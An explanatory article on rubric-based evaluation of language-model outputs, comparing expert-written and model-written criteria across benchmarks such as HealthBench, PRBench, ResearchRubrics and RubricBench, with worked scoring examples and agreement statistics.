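# Human-written and model-written rubrics: which give more trustworthy scores for open-ended AI outputs?

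## What is a rubric, and when can its scores be trusted?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and in the last few years AI researchers have adopted them to score what large language models write. Usually a second language model reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion, and a simple formula turns those verdicts into a score. The criteria may come from doctors, lawyers or other experts in the task, or from a language model that drafts them in seconds. The same response can get one score under the experts' criteria and a different score under the model's.

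Many tasks need no rubric. A sum has one right answer, and a few lines of code can check a model's answer against it. That method doesn't work for open-ended requests. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an AI research assistant to analyse what drives renewable energy adoption in Asia. Two good reports on that subject might share almost no sentences and rely on different sources. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, makes the same point about medical answers and professional analysis, where an exact match can't measure quality because there is no reference answer.

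An evaluator could still ask a language model for one overall grade, say 7 out of 10. But nobody could see what standard the model applied, or whether it deducted points for a factual error, a missing topic or a dull style. A rubric is a written standard, separate from whoever applies it, so a reader who disputes the score can point to the criterion or verdict that seems wrong.

### Origins in educational assessment

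The word *rubric* comes from *ruber*, Latin for red, because monks began each major section of a copied book with red letters. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, gives this history in ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997). He dates the modern sense to about two decades earlier, when people who scored student compositions began to call their scoring rules rubrics. Popham distinguishes two ways of using a rubric. A holistic scorer considers all the criteria together and gives a single overall judgement. An analytic scorer scores each criterion separately and may or may not add up the scores.

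Vanguri's *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) About Style* traces the practice, which is older than its name, to a 1961 study at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. To show how much readers differ when nobody tells them what to look for, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton had 53 readers from six fields, including law, business and natural science, grade 300 essays by college freshmen. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories and reduced these to five factors: ideas, form, flavor, mechanics and wording. They thought objective tests could probably measure mechanics and wording, but they saw no reliable way to measure ideas, form and flavor, which are much of what makes an essay worth reading.

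Writing teachers never settled whether analytic scoring improves on holistic scoring. Haswell and Elliot's history of holistic scoring describes the case for rapidly judging a whole piece of writing instead of counting its features. Sadler, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that criteria fixed in advance cannot represent the full complexity of a judgement of quality and can distort the grade. AI evaluation has mostly moved toward analytic scoring. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add a third level, "atomic", in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no proposition. Sadler's objection applies fully to atomic criteria, because each one can be marked correctly and still contribute to a total grade that no competent reader would give.

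### Criteria, weights and the score

A criterion is one stated requirement. Its weight is a number that expresses how much it matters. The judge is the language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion; some papers call it a verifier or grader. If criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, and the verdict *v<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the usual score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

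A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call emergency services now | 5 | pass | 5 |
| Warns the person not to drive to hospital | 3 | fail | 0 |
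| Uses plain words | 1 | pass | 1 |

The response scores 6/9, or 0.67. The weights come from *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which assigns 5 to critical criteria, 3 to major ones and 1 to minor ones. The simplest alternative is to count every criterion equally. The evaluator can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single score, which takes little work but again hides how much each criterion contributed.

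Some criteria describe faults and carry negative weights. Sharma and colleagues use a scale from −5 to +5, where −4 and −5 mark errors serious enough to make a response harmful or invalid. If the chest-pain rubric also included the criterion "suggests taking someone else's prescription medicine", with weight −4, a response that committed this fault but met the same other criteria as before would score (5 + 1 − 4)/9, or 0.22. The denominator excludes the penalty, so a faultless response can still score 1. Heavy penalties can push the total below zero, in which case *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of scoring, sets the score to 0.

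The criteria so far are binary. Ordinal criteria have ordered levels. In *ResearchRubrics*, for example, the judge may answer "partially satisfied", which earns half the weight. Half credit for the warning about driving would raise the first response's score from 0.67 to 0.83. Nominal criteria sort responses into categories that have no natural order, and each category is assigned a value.

The chest-pain rubric is task-specific, meaning that its author wrote it for one prompt and it can't be used for a question about tax. A generic rubric ("accurate, complete, clear") fits nearly any prompt. Popham, writing for ASCD, found task-specific criteria worthless for teaching, though he granted that they speed up scoring and help scorers agree. He also mocked general criteria that describe very good work only as very good. The objection about teaching matters less for scoring AI outputs, and task-specific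 rubrics are attractive there because they can include requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the user doesn't mention them.

### Three ways for a score to go wrong

A judge can't make up for wrong or missing criteria. If the chest-pain rubric has no line about emergency services, a response that recommends going to bed early can get full marks even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

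The judge can also return wrong verdicts on sound criteria. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this on 210 short science answers, each built from a known set of statements so that the correct verdict on every checklist line was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, gave usable output on 180 of them and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Almost all its errors were in the answer's favor. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

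Finally, even when the criteria are good and the verdicts are correct, poor weighting can make the total score misleading. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response that names the wrong capital of France outscores one that answers Paris, because the wrong response has a heading and a friendly closing. With three equally weighted criteria, the wrong response would score 2/3 and the correct one 1/3. If correctness had a weight of 5 and the other two criteria had weights of 1, the wrong response would score 2/7 and the correct one 5/7.

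Yang and colleagues tested how much the weights matter in practice by changing only the weights on six sets of response pairs, keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. They replaced equal weights with weights derived by asking a model to compare the criteria two at a time and choose the more important one. The share of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score rose by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The gain is real but small, and it may be slightly overstated because they tuned two settings of the method separately for each set.

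The general way to tell these errors apart is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed. Zhang and colleagues run the same judge on the same pairs three times: without a rubric, with a rubric the judge writes itself, and with one written by people. Any difference between the last two runs comes from the criteria. The separation isn't perfect, because a vague criterion such as "explains the risks adequately" makes the judge more likely to reach wrong verdicts, and the comparison attributes those mistakes to the rubric, arguably correctly.

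### Reliability, validity and discrimination

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if it measures what matters. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language models as judges, random errors damage reliability by scattering repeated results, while systematic errors damage validity by pushing results in one direction. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adopts the rule from educational measurement that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

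It is easy to build a rubric that gives consistent scores but doesn't measure whether an answer is good. For example, a rubric could give the chest-pain answers one point each for having a heading, running to at least 100 words and ending politely. Any competent judge would give the same scores on different days, and two judges would rarely disagree. But a long, polite answer with a heading would score 3/3 even if it told the person to sleep off the pain.

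*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a mistake in an experiment that set out to count false assertions by teams of AI agents. The researchers asked the judge about any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent that correctly reported a teammate's mistake was marked as hallucinating. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the researchers scored their labels in the same way, so better judges, or more of them, would not have helped. The miscount also affected some set-ups more than others, which biased the comparison between them instead of just adding noise.

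Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare such instruments to a thermometer stuck on one reading, which is perfectly consistent but doesn't track the temperature. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence. At the setting used for comparison, the judges correctly kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the substance of a claim alone, but correctly changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit altered how far the claim went. Most earlier tests of judges checked only for stability, and these seven would have looked fine on them.

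A low reliability coefficient can mean that the answers were similar in quality, not that the judge made many errors. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality.

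Discrimination is a rubric's ability to separate better responses from worse ones. A criterion that every response passes adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help identify the better ones. Discrimination depends on the responses being scored, and all current models may pass a criterion that separated the models of two years ago. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore also want "headroom", the capacity to register flaws in stronger future models. Discrimination doesn't guarantee validity, since a rubric that rewards length alone separates responses very well. Checking whether the criteria are the right ones requires other methods, such as the content validity ratio, which measures how far a panel agrees that a criterion is essential.

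### Measures of agreement

Researchers compare rubrics and judges with four main statistics, and each of them can look good while something is wrong.

**Preference accuracy** is the share of response pairs in which the response people preferred also gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. The measure doesn't account for why a response scored higher, so a rubric that picks the right response because of its heading gets full credit. The treatment of close pairs also matters. Yang and colleagues give a tie half credit, while Tkachenko and colleagues drop every pair whose scores differ by 0.10 or less. Dropping these pairs reduces the influence of noise in the judge, but it leaves the hard cases unmeasured.

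**Cohen's kappa** corrects the agreement between two raters for luck. With *p<sub>o</sub>* the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement to expect if each rater handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges mark the reports of three AI research systems. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly 54%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. Kappa doesn't measure whether the verdicts are correct, since two judges with the same blind spot can agree on the same mistake.

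**Macro F1** compares a judge's verdicts with those of human experts. For each possible verdict, precision is how often the judge was right when it gave that verdict, and recall is how often it gave that verdict when the experts did. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average over the verdicts. Averaging prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the most common verdict. If 90% of criteria deserve a pass, a judge that always answers "pass" is right 90% of the time but has a macro F1 of about 0.47. In *ResearchRubrics*, judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partially satisfied" was added, although part of the drop is because three verdicts are harder to guess than two. Macro F1 ignores the criteria's weights, so an error on a criterion about emergency services counts no more than an error on one about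 plain words.

**Spearman rank correlation** ranks the responses by each of two sets of scores and correlates the ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. Only the order counts, so scoring every response too high by the same amount doesn't lower the correlation. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found a Spearman correlation of 0.81 between a judge's scores and the reference scores, but the judge's scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a judge may be good enough for ranking two chatbots, but if a medical answer must score 0.8 before a patient sees it, the judge will let through answers that deserve 0.63.

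## How do experts and language models write rubrics?

A three-line rubric for chest pain is quick to write, but a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts for comparing AI systems) can need tens of thousands of criteria. Several benchmark teams have paid doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write these criteria, while other researchers have tried using a language model instead.

### How experts write criteria

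The largest of the expert-written sets is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. Most of these criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across conversations, including one about referring emergencies. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries. The median rubric had 12 criteria. About 85% of all the criteria were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content that a response should avoid.

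Researchers can also use the shared criteria to test a judge. Physicians graded 29,511 model responses against these criteria, producing 60,896 grades that can be compared with the judge's verdicts. The grades don't cover the conversation-specific criteria, so this comparison tests a judge only on the smaller, more general part of the rubric.

Medicine has largely adopted this division of labour. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which examines HealthBench Professional and two other clinical benchmarks, says the reason is that physicians can write weighted criteria once and a model can then apply them to any number of answers. Each criterion in HealthBench Professional is worth a number of points, but some criteria combine several requirements, so a response that meets most of them can still lose all the points for that criterion.

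Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe the steps most fully in *PRBench*, a benchmark for law and finance from the data company Scale AI. They recruited 182 professionals, checked their CVs and tested them. The lawyers needed a JD (the American law degree) or equivalent, and the finance specialists needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years of experience. Each expert wrote questions in their own speciality, based on what they, their colleagues or their clients would ask. In about 30% of cases, the expert built up the question over several turns with a chatbot. The same expert then wrote 10 to 30 criteria for judging the final answer.

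Akyürek and colleagues gave the experts rules for writing criteria. Each criterion had to be correct, test exactly one thing, and have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on. It also had to contain all the information needed to apply it, which matters a great deal when the judge is a language model. A judge can check "says that the time limit is six years" just by reading the response, whereas checking "gives the correct time limit for the claim" also requires knowing the limit. Together, the criteria had to cover every aspect of a perfect response without penalising any mistake twice.

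The expert set each weight by picking one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a whole number within that level. A critically important criterion gets 8 to 10 points and a slightly important one gets 1 to 3. Faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code, get negative numbers down to −10. Akyürek and colleagues expect the two-step choice to make weights less noisy, and it probably does. But the number is still a professional's estimate, and nothing in the procedure ties the difference between an 8 and a 10 to how much harm the omission would cause a client.

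A second expert in the field then reviewed and edited the draft, and an automatic check looked for breaches of the writing rules. Reviewers also read a random sample. Finally, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and 93.9% were marked "agree". That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because accepting a sensible criterion takes less effort than thinking of it unprompted. Voting on existing criteria also can't reveal a requirement that everybody forgot.

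Three people worked on each prompt in *ResearchRubrics*. One wrote the prompt and a draft rubric, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. Mandatory criteria have weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, and optional criteria have weights closer to zero. Sharma and colleagues didn't let language models draft or suggest any criteria, because people who only check a model's draft may anchor on it, accepting the draft's priorities and correcting the details.

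Sharma and colleagues use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who is good at designing and evaluating tasks. These experts chose subjects they were familiar with but did not necessarily specialize in, so the rubric for a historical question did not have to come from a historian. The label "expert-written" is therefore weaker evidence of subject expertise here than in HealthBench, where physicians wrote about medicine.

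| Benchmark | Writers | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | median about 12 |
| PRBench | 182 legal and finance professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 | median 16 (finance), 17 (law) |
| ResearchRubrics | people with strong STEM backgrounds, three per prompt | 101 | 2,593 | mean about 26 |

*ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or roughly an hour for each criterion and 28 hours for each prompt. Those hours include other work on the benchmark, such as writing and revising the prompts, so the criteria alone took less time. Even at half an hour per criterion, a rubric of 26 criteria would take 13 hours to write.

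### How language models write criteria

Model-based methods differ mainly in what the model is given when it writes the rubric. The simplest methods give it only the prompt. In TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model turns an instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces the request given to the model. The request allows questions about anything the instruction states, plus "generally sensible criteria for the problem domain". It usually calls for two to eight questions, which should avoid vague wording and reuse the instruction's phrasing where appropriate. Reusing the phrasing keeps a checklist on topic, but it also favours what the user thought to mention over what the user didn't know to ask.

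Zhou and Tan (2026) introduced *AutoChecklist*, a software library that reimplements ten checklist methods, and tested TICK on 100 pairs of responses. One OpenAI model wrote the checklists and a larger one applied them. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Ties are to be expected with short checklists, because eight unweighted questions allow only nine different scores. The test shows that a checklist written from the prompt alone contains useful information, but it included no human-written checklists for comparison.

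*RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for a different purpose, making a small, cheap model usable as a judge. GPT-4o writes 5 to 10 questions for each prompt, and the small model answers them for any number of responses, so the expensive model runs only once per prompt. Zhou and Tan's version of the method also gives the checklist writer a reference response. In one *RocketEval* example, the user asks for the date of the fifteenth day after Christmas 2024, and a checklist question asks whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025", so the small judge doesn't have to work out the date. But if the checklist writer had miscounted, the judge would reject every correct answer.

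Wei and colleagues found that this help made a very small model, Qwen2-1.5B, agree more often with the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They agreed 36.4% of the time when Qwen2-1.5B analysed and compared responses by itself, and 58.2% when it read GPT-4o's analysis first, close to the 60.7% agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. A small judge given checklists instead of full analyses ranked AI models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.965), at about 2% of the cost of using GPT-4o as the judge. Ranking whole models is easier than scoring single answers, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out.

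**People choose the qualities to measure.** In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people select qualities such as the fluency of a summary and divide each into parts such as grammar, formatting and readability. Each part has a seed question, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then writes more detailed versions of some seed questions (are proper nouns spelled correctly?) and adds others from a new angle (are all sentences complete?). A final pass removes duplicates, questions that stray from the intended quality, and questions where "yes" wouldn't mean better writing. The resulting checklist is generic, unlike TICK's, because it is used for every summary in the dataset.

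Lee and colleagues had considered letting the model choose the parts as well, but found that its choices often did not match the benchmark's definitions. For instance, it mixed up fluency and coherence. The step from spelling to complete sentences suggests that expansion carries a similar risk even when people supply the starting point. Sharma and colleagues tested a related kind of expansion by having a model add qualifiers and examples to their expert-written criteria. The judges' agreement with human verdicts, measured by macro F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. When people added short examples instead, agreement rose by a few points. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, saw better correlation with human ratings after filtering, so the filter may account for much of their method's benefit.

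**Contrasting good and bad responses.** A model can also infer criteria from examples. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a prompt with two or more responses, tells it which was preferred, and asks for criteria that explain the difference. The model writes "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, and "principles", which describe less tangible qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the responses using its rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if it leads to the wrong preference. They train a smaller model on the remaining rubrics, and that model needs only the prompt to write a rubric for a new task.

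Only some of the preferences are human. For science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues ranked the responses with reward models, models trained to predict what people prefer, and for some instruction-following tasks an automatic check picked the better response. The filter is also a weak test, because it tests a rubric on the same labelled responses the model saw when writing it. If the better response happened to be longer, "gives a thorough explanation" would pass the filter whether or not thoroughness was the reason for the preference. The finished system predicted preferences better than comparable models, with an average of 70.1% against 57.7% for the same base model without the training. But Liu and colleagues trained the judge as well as the rubric writer, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better criteria.

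**Combining several models.** *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model given only the prompt tends to produce generic or irrelevant criteria, and that any single model has blind spots. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, therefore each draft criteria from the prompt, a reference response and a set of general principles for good rubrics. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model uses two high-scoring responses to add criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a criterion about how efficiently the code handles unusual inputs.

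Li and colleagues did this for about 110,000 prompts. Writing and medical prompts ended up with more than 30 criteria each on average, and even a strong model scored only about 0.6. The low score shows that models can still improve on these rubrics, but not that the hard criteria are the right ones, since irrelevant criteria can also be hard to meet. A training experiment gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took questions from an existing set with model-written rubrics, replaced only the rubrics, and trained a model to score well on them. It scored 62.1 on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, compared with 47.7 when trained with the old rubrics. The gain came from the rubrics and is large enough to show that model-written rubrics vary widely in quality. Other pipelines go further by repairing criteria that fail a test or having an expert correct the draft.

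**Training a generator on human preferences.** Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, asked people to compare reports, which is easier than writing criteria. They recruited 16 annotators with at least a master's degree and collected judgments on 5,651 pairs, each made up of two research reports on the same question. At least three annotators chose the better report in each pair, and the majority decided. They then trained a model to write weighted rubrics by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from those that earn a reward. A rubric earns +1 if it gives the preferred report the higher score and −1 if it doesn't. Badly formatted rubrics incur a penalty, and another model adds marks for coherence and coverage.

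On pairs held back from training, the best generator's rubrics picked the preferred report 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.8% for rubrics from GPT-5, which had no such training. Most of that lead came from training on human preferences, since a generator trained only on another model's judgments of its rubrics reached 61.5%. The lead over GPT-5 amounts to fewer than 30 of roughly 565 test pairs, so it is useful but not decisive. A generic rubric written by people did worst, at 48.8%, slightly below chance, so human authorship evidently didn't make up for using the same criteria on every question.

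Lv and colleagues take 71.4%, the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other, as the practical ceiling for such a system. That seems too low, because the labels are majority votes, and the share of unanimous decisions implies that a typical annotator sided with the majority about 86% of the time, counting the annotator's own vote. The generator also had few examples from which to learn to write criteria that catch obvious falsehoods, because Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors before annotation and kept the two best for each question. This filtering did make the comparisons usefully difficult.

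### One prompt, two rubrics

The following example is an illustration and comes from no benchmark. A tenant in England writes that their landlord is keeping a £1,200 deposit "for cleaning", five weeks after they moved out, and never gave them any paperwork about the deposit. They ask what they can do. A solicitor using PRBench's weights might write:

- States that the landlord had to protect the deposit in an approved scheme within 30 days of receiving it (+8)
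- States that a court can order a penalty of one to three times the deposit (+9)
- Tells the tenant to ask each of the approved schemes whether it holds the deposit (+7)
- States that the landlord cannot charge for fair wear and tear (+5)
- Says that a scheme's free dispute service will handle the case even if the deposit was never protected (−8)

A model given only the prompt might produce these questions:

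- Does the response explain how the tenant can try to recover the deposit?
- Does the response address the deduction for cleaning?
- Does the response explain the rules on protecting deposits in England?
- Does the response address the missing paperwork?
- Does the response suggest collecting evidence, such as photographs and the check-in inventory?
- Is the response clear and easy to follow?

Suppose an answer covers all these subjects but wrongly says that the landlord had 90 days to protect the deposit and that the penalty can reach five times the deposit. It would probably pass all six of the model's questions, but it would fail the solicitor's two most heavily weighted requirements.

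The solicitor's list also has faults. It leaves out evidence, which could decide the dispute over cleaning. If Parliament changed the 30-day limit, the criterion would fail correct answers until someone updated it. A model can also write specific criteria. It might well include the 30-day rule if asked for exact legal requirements or shown a good reference answer, but someone would then have to check the number.

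### The case for each author

Supporters of expert-written rubrics argue that experts know relevant things that aren't in the prompt. For example, the tenant didn't mention a penalty because they had never heard of it. Chen and colleagues call human experts' contribution in high-stakes fields "irreplaceable", and Sharma and colleagues warn that automatic generation can miss the nuances of a field.

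Another argument for expert-written rubrics is accountability. Sharma and colleagues object to the "circularity and limited oversight" of benchmarks in which a model writes both the rubrics and the reference reports. If a model also writes the answers and judges them, a mistaken belief about deposit law can pass through every stage unnoticed. A solicitor who wrote a criterion can defend it, cite the statute or admit the error, but nobody is answerable for a model-written criterion unless a person reviews it and takes responsibility. This argument is sound, but it supports making an expert responsible for the rubric more than having that expert write every line. *Are We Grading Properly?* also points out that physicians may get the medicine right and still write a rubric that measures badly.

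The first argument for using models is that they save human labor. At *ResearchRubrics*' rate of 28 hours per prompt, rubrics for RubricHub's 110,000 prompts would take about 3 million hours, or some 1,500 people working for a year. The rate includes other work, but even at a quarter of it, nearly everyone would lack the staff to do the job. Lv and colleagues still expect to need human effort, but they want to collect it once, as preferences that train a rubric generator, so that experts don't have to start again with every new question. Models are also faster, since a developer can have criteria for a new prompt at once instead of recruiting three specialists.

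Advocates of model-written rubrics also promise consistency, but the evidence for this is less direct. Lee and colleagues found that checklists raised the average agreement between different judges by 0.45 compared with rating scales. That gain, however, comes from asking narrow yes-or-no questions, which people can write too. A model does follow the same instructions for every prompt, whereas 262 physicians will have different ideas about what deserves a criterion. Liu and colleagues still criticize the consistency of rubrics produced by direct prompting, and add that using commercial models this way can be expensive at scale.

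Li and colleagues' stronger claim is about coverage. They say existing rubric collections stay within a few specialised fields, while theirs spans science, medicine, writing, instruction following and everyday chat. A system may do well on 101 prompts because those prompts happen to suit it, and testing it on thousands reduces the role of luck. But more prompts help only with errors that vary from one rubric to the next. If a model habitually writes criteria that check whether an answer mentions the rules but not whether it states them correctly, all 110,000 rubrics will have the same omission.

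## With the same judge, whose criteria better predict human preferences?

On difficult response pairs, human-written criteria predict human preferences much better than model-written ones. The most direct evidence comes from RubricBench (March 2026), in which Zhang and colleagues kept the judge and the responses fixed and changed only who wrote the criteria. All seven judges chose the preferred response more often with human criteria, by 22 to 28 percentage points, a difference Zhang and colleagues call the rubric gap. Another team has since found nearly the same gap on the same pairs, but its size is probably due in part to how the pairs were chosen.

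### How RubricBench works

The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of responses from existing public datasets, covering general chat, instruction following, science and mathematics, programming, and safety. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse response looks better because of its length, formatting or tone, so an evaluator who is impressed by a long and tidy answer will tend to choose the wrong one.

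Two annotators wrote criteria for each prompt, and a senior reviewer reconciled their versions. They worked from the instruction alone, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the response they wanted to win. The nine annotators were practitioners and PhD candidates in computer science or related fields, all with experience evaluating language models. So "human-written" means something different here than in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria.

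Each judge compared every pair of responses with no rubric, with its own criteria, and with the human-written criteria. To get the judge's own criteria, Zhang and colleagues gave it the instruction and asked for a checklist in the style of OpenRubrics. They left out the training on preferences that the full OpenRubrics method uses. With either rubric, the judge marked whether each response met each criterion, then picked a winner. It didn't have to add up points, so it could weigh some criteria more heavily than others.

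| Judge | No rubric | Own criteria | Human criteria | Gap (human − own) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

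With 1,147 pairs, chance can move each accuracy by about 3 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. The source of the criteria also mattered more than the strength of the judge. GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, scored 13 points higher in accuracy with human criteria than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

With their own criteria, the five strongest judges gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points over using no rubric, though DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19.

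Zhang and colleagues then checked whether more computation would help. Sampling more rubrics for each prompt did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini went from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57%. Asking the model to refine its rubric changed accuracy by about one point or less. Adding human criteria did help. With two human criteria picked at random, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4%, 17 points higher than with its own complete rubric. With eight, it was 85.3%.

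Human evaluators also did better with the human-written criteria. On 100 random pairs, two people picked the preferred response 92% of the time when they followed the human criteria and 61% when they followed criteria written by Gemini. The Gemini judge scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from model judges understanding human wording better. But the sample is small, and the test didn't include people working without a rubric, so we can't tell whether the generated criteria misled people or just failed to help.

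### How much the two sets of criteria overlap

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria directly, using two measures. Rubric recall is the share of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. The unmatched-criteria rate, which they call the "hallucination rate", is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion. It does not measure false facts in the responses.

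The tenancy deposit example from the previous section shows how the measures work. The solicitor wrote five criteria and the model wrote six questions. Suppose the model adds two more, one about the 30-day limit and one about the penalty of one to three times the deposit. Two of the solicitor's five criteria now have a match, and six of the model's eight don't:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\% \qquad \text{unmatched-criteria rate} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

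Zhang and colleagues counted a generated criterion as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as the human one. "Does the response explain the rules on protecting deposits in England?" doesn't match the 30-day criterion, because it could accept an answer that states the wrong limit. A language model did the matching, and it agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample of 200 generated criteria.

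They applied the measures to five ways of generating criteria. The previous section described four of them. The fifth, Auto-Rubric, is designed to extract reusable criteria from preference data.

| Method | Criteria per prompt | Rubric recall | Unmatched-criteria rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
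| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval recovered the most human criteria, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to people choosing the qualities it starts from. RocketEval had the lowest unmatched rate, but it wrote the fewest criteria and missed almost two-thirds of the human ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a similar shortfall on HealthBench, where a small model captured some of the general intent of the physicians' criteria but not their clinical detail.

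### Two requests with a false or missing premise

In one RubricBench example, a user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". MongoDB organizes data differently from traditional databases, whose standard language is SQL, so a short program can't convert every query. One response supplies a partial converter and claims it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage is unrealistic and proposes converting a defined subset of queries.

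The human rubric required a response to admit that covering "all cases" was impossible, state which cases it would and wouldn't support, and write code for the supported ones. The generated rubric required full coverage, as well as a specific software library and programming pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. The response that was honest about its limits won under the human criteria but lost under the generated ones because it was incomplete.

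The same request also appears in Zhang and colleagues' list of mistakes that judges make with human criteria. They count it as an error to choose a response that compiles but has only comments where the conversion code should be. This may be a different pair of responses, but it shows that even a response that admits a limit still needs working code for the part it promises.

In the second example, a user writes "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The answer depends heavily on that rate. A single deposit of 120,000, compounded yearly, grows to about 291,000 at 3% and about 689,000 at 6%. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total.

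The human rubric required the response to notice the missing information, avoid a calculation based on guesses, and ask the user for the rate. The generated rubric checked whether the arithmetic was right under whatever assumptions the response had made. It therefore favored the response that made up a rate and penalized the one that asked for it, because the latter contained no number.

The human rubric is better here but imperfect. Its ban on guessed parameters would count against a response such as "at 3% you would have about 291,000; what rate are you getting?", even though that response discloses its guess and many users would probably like it best.

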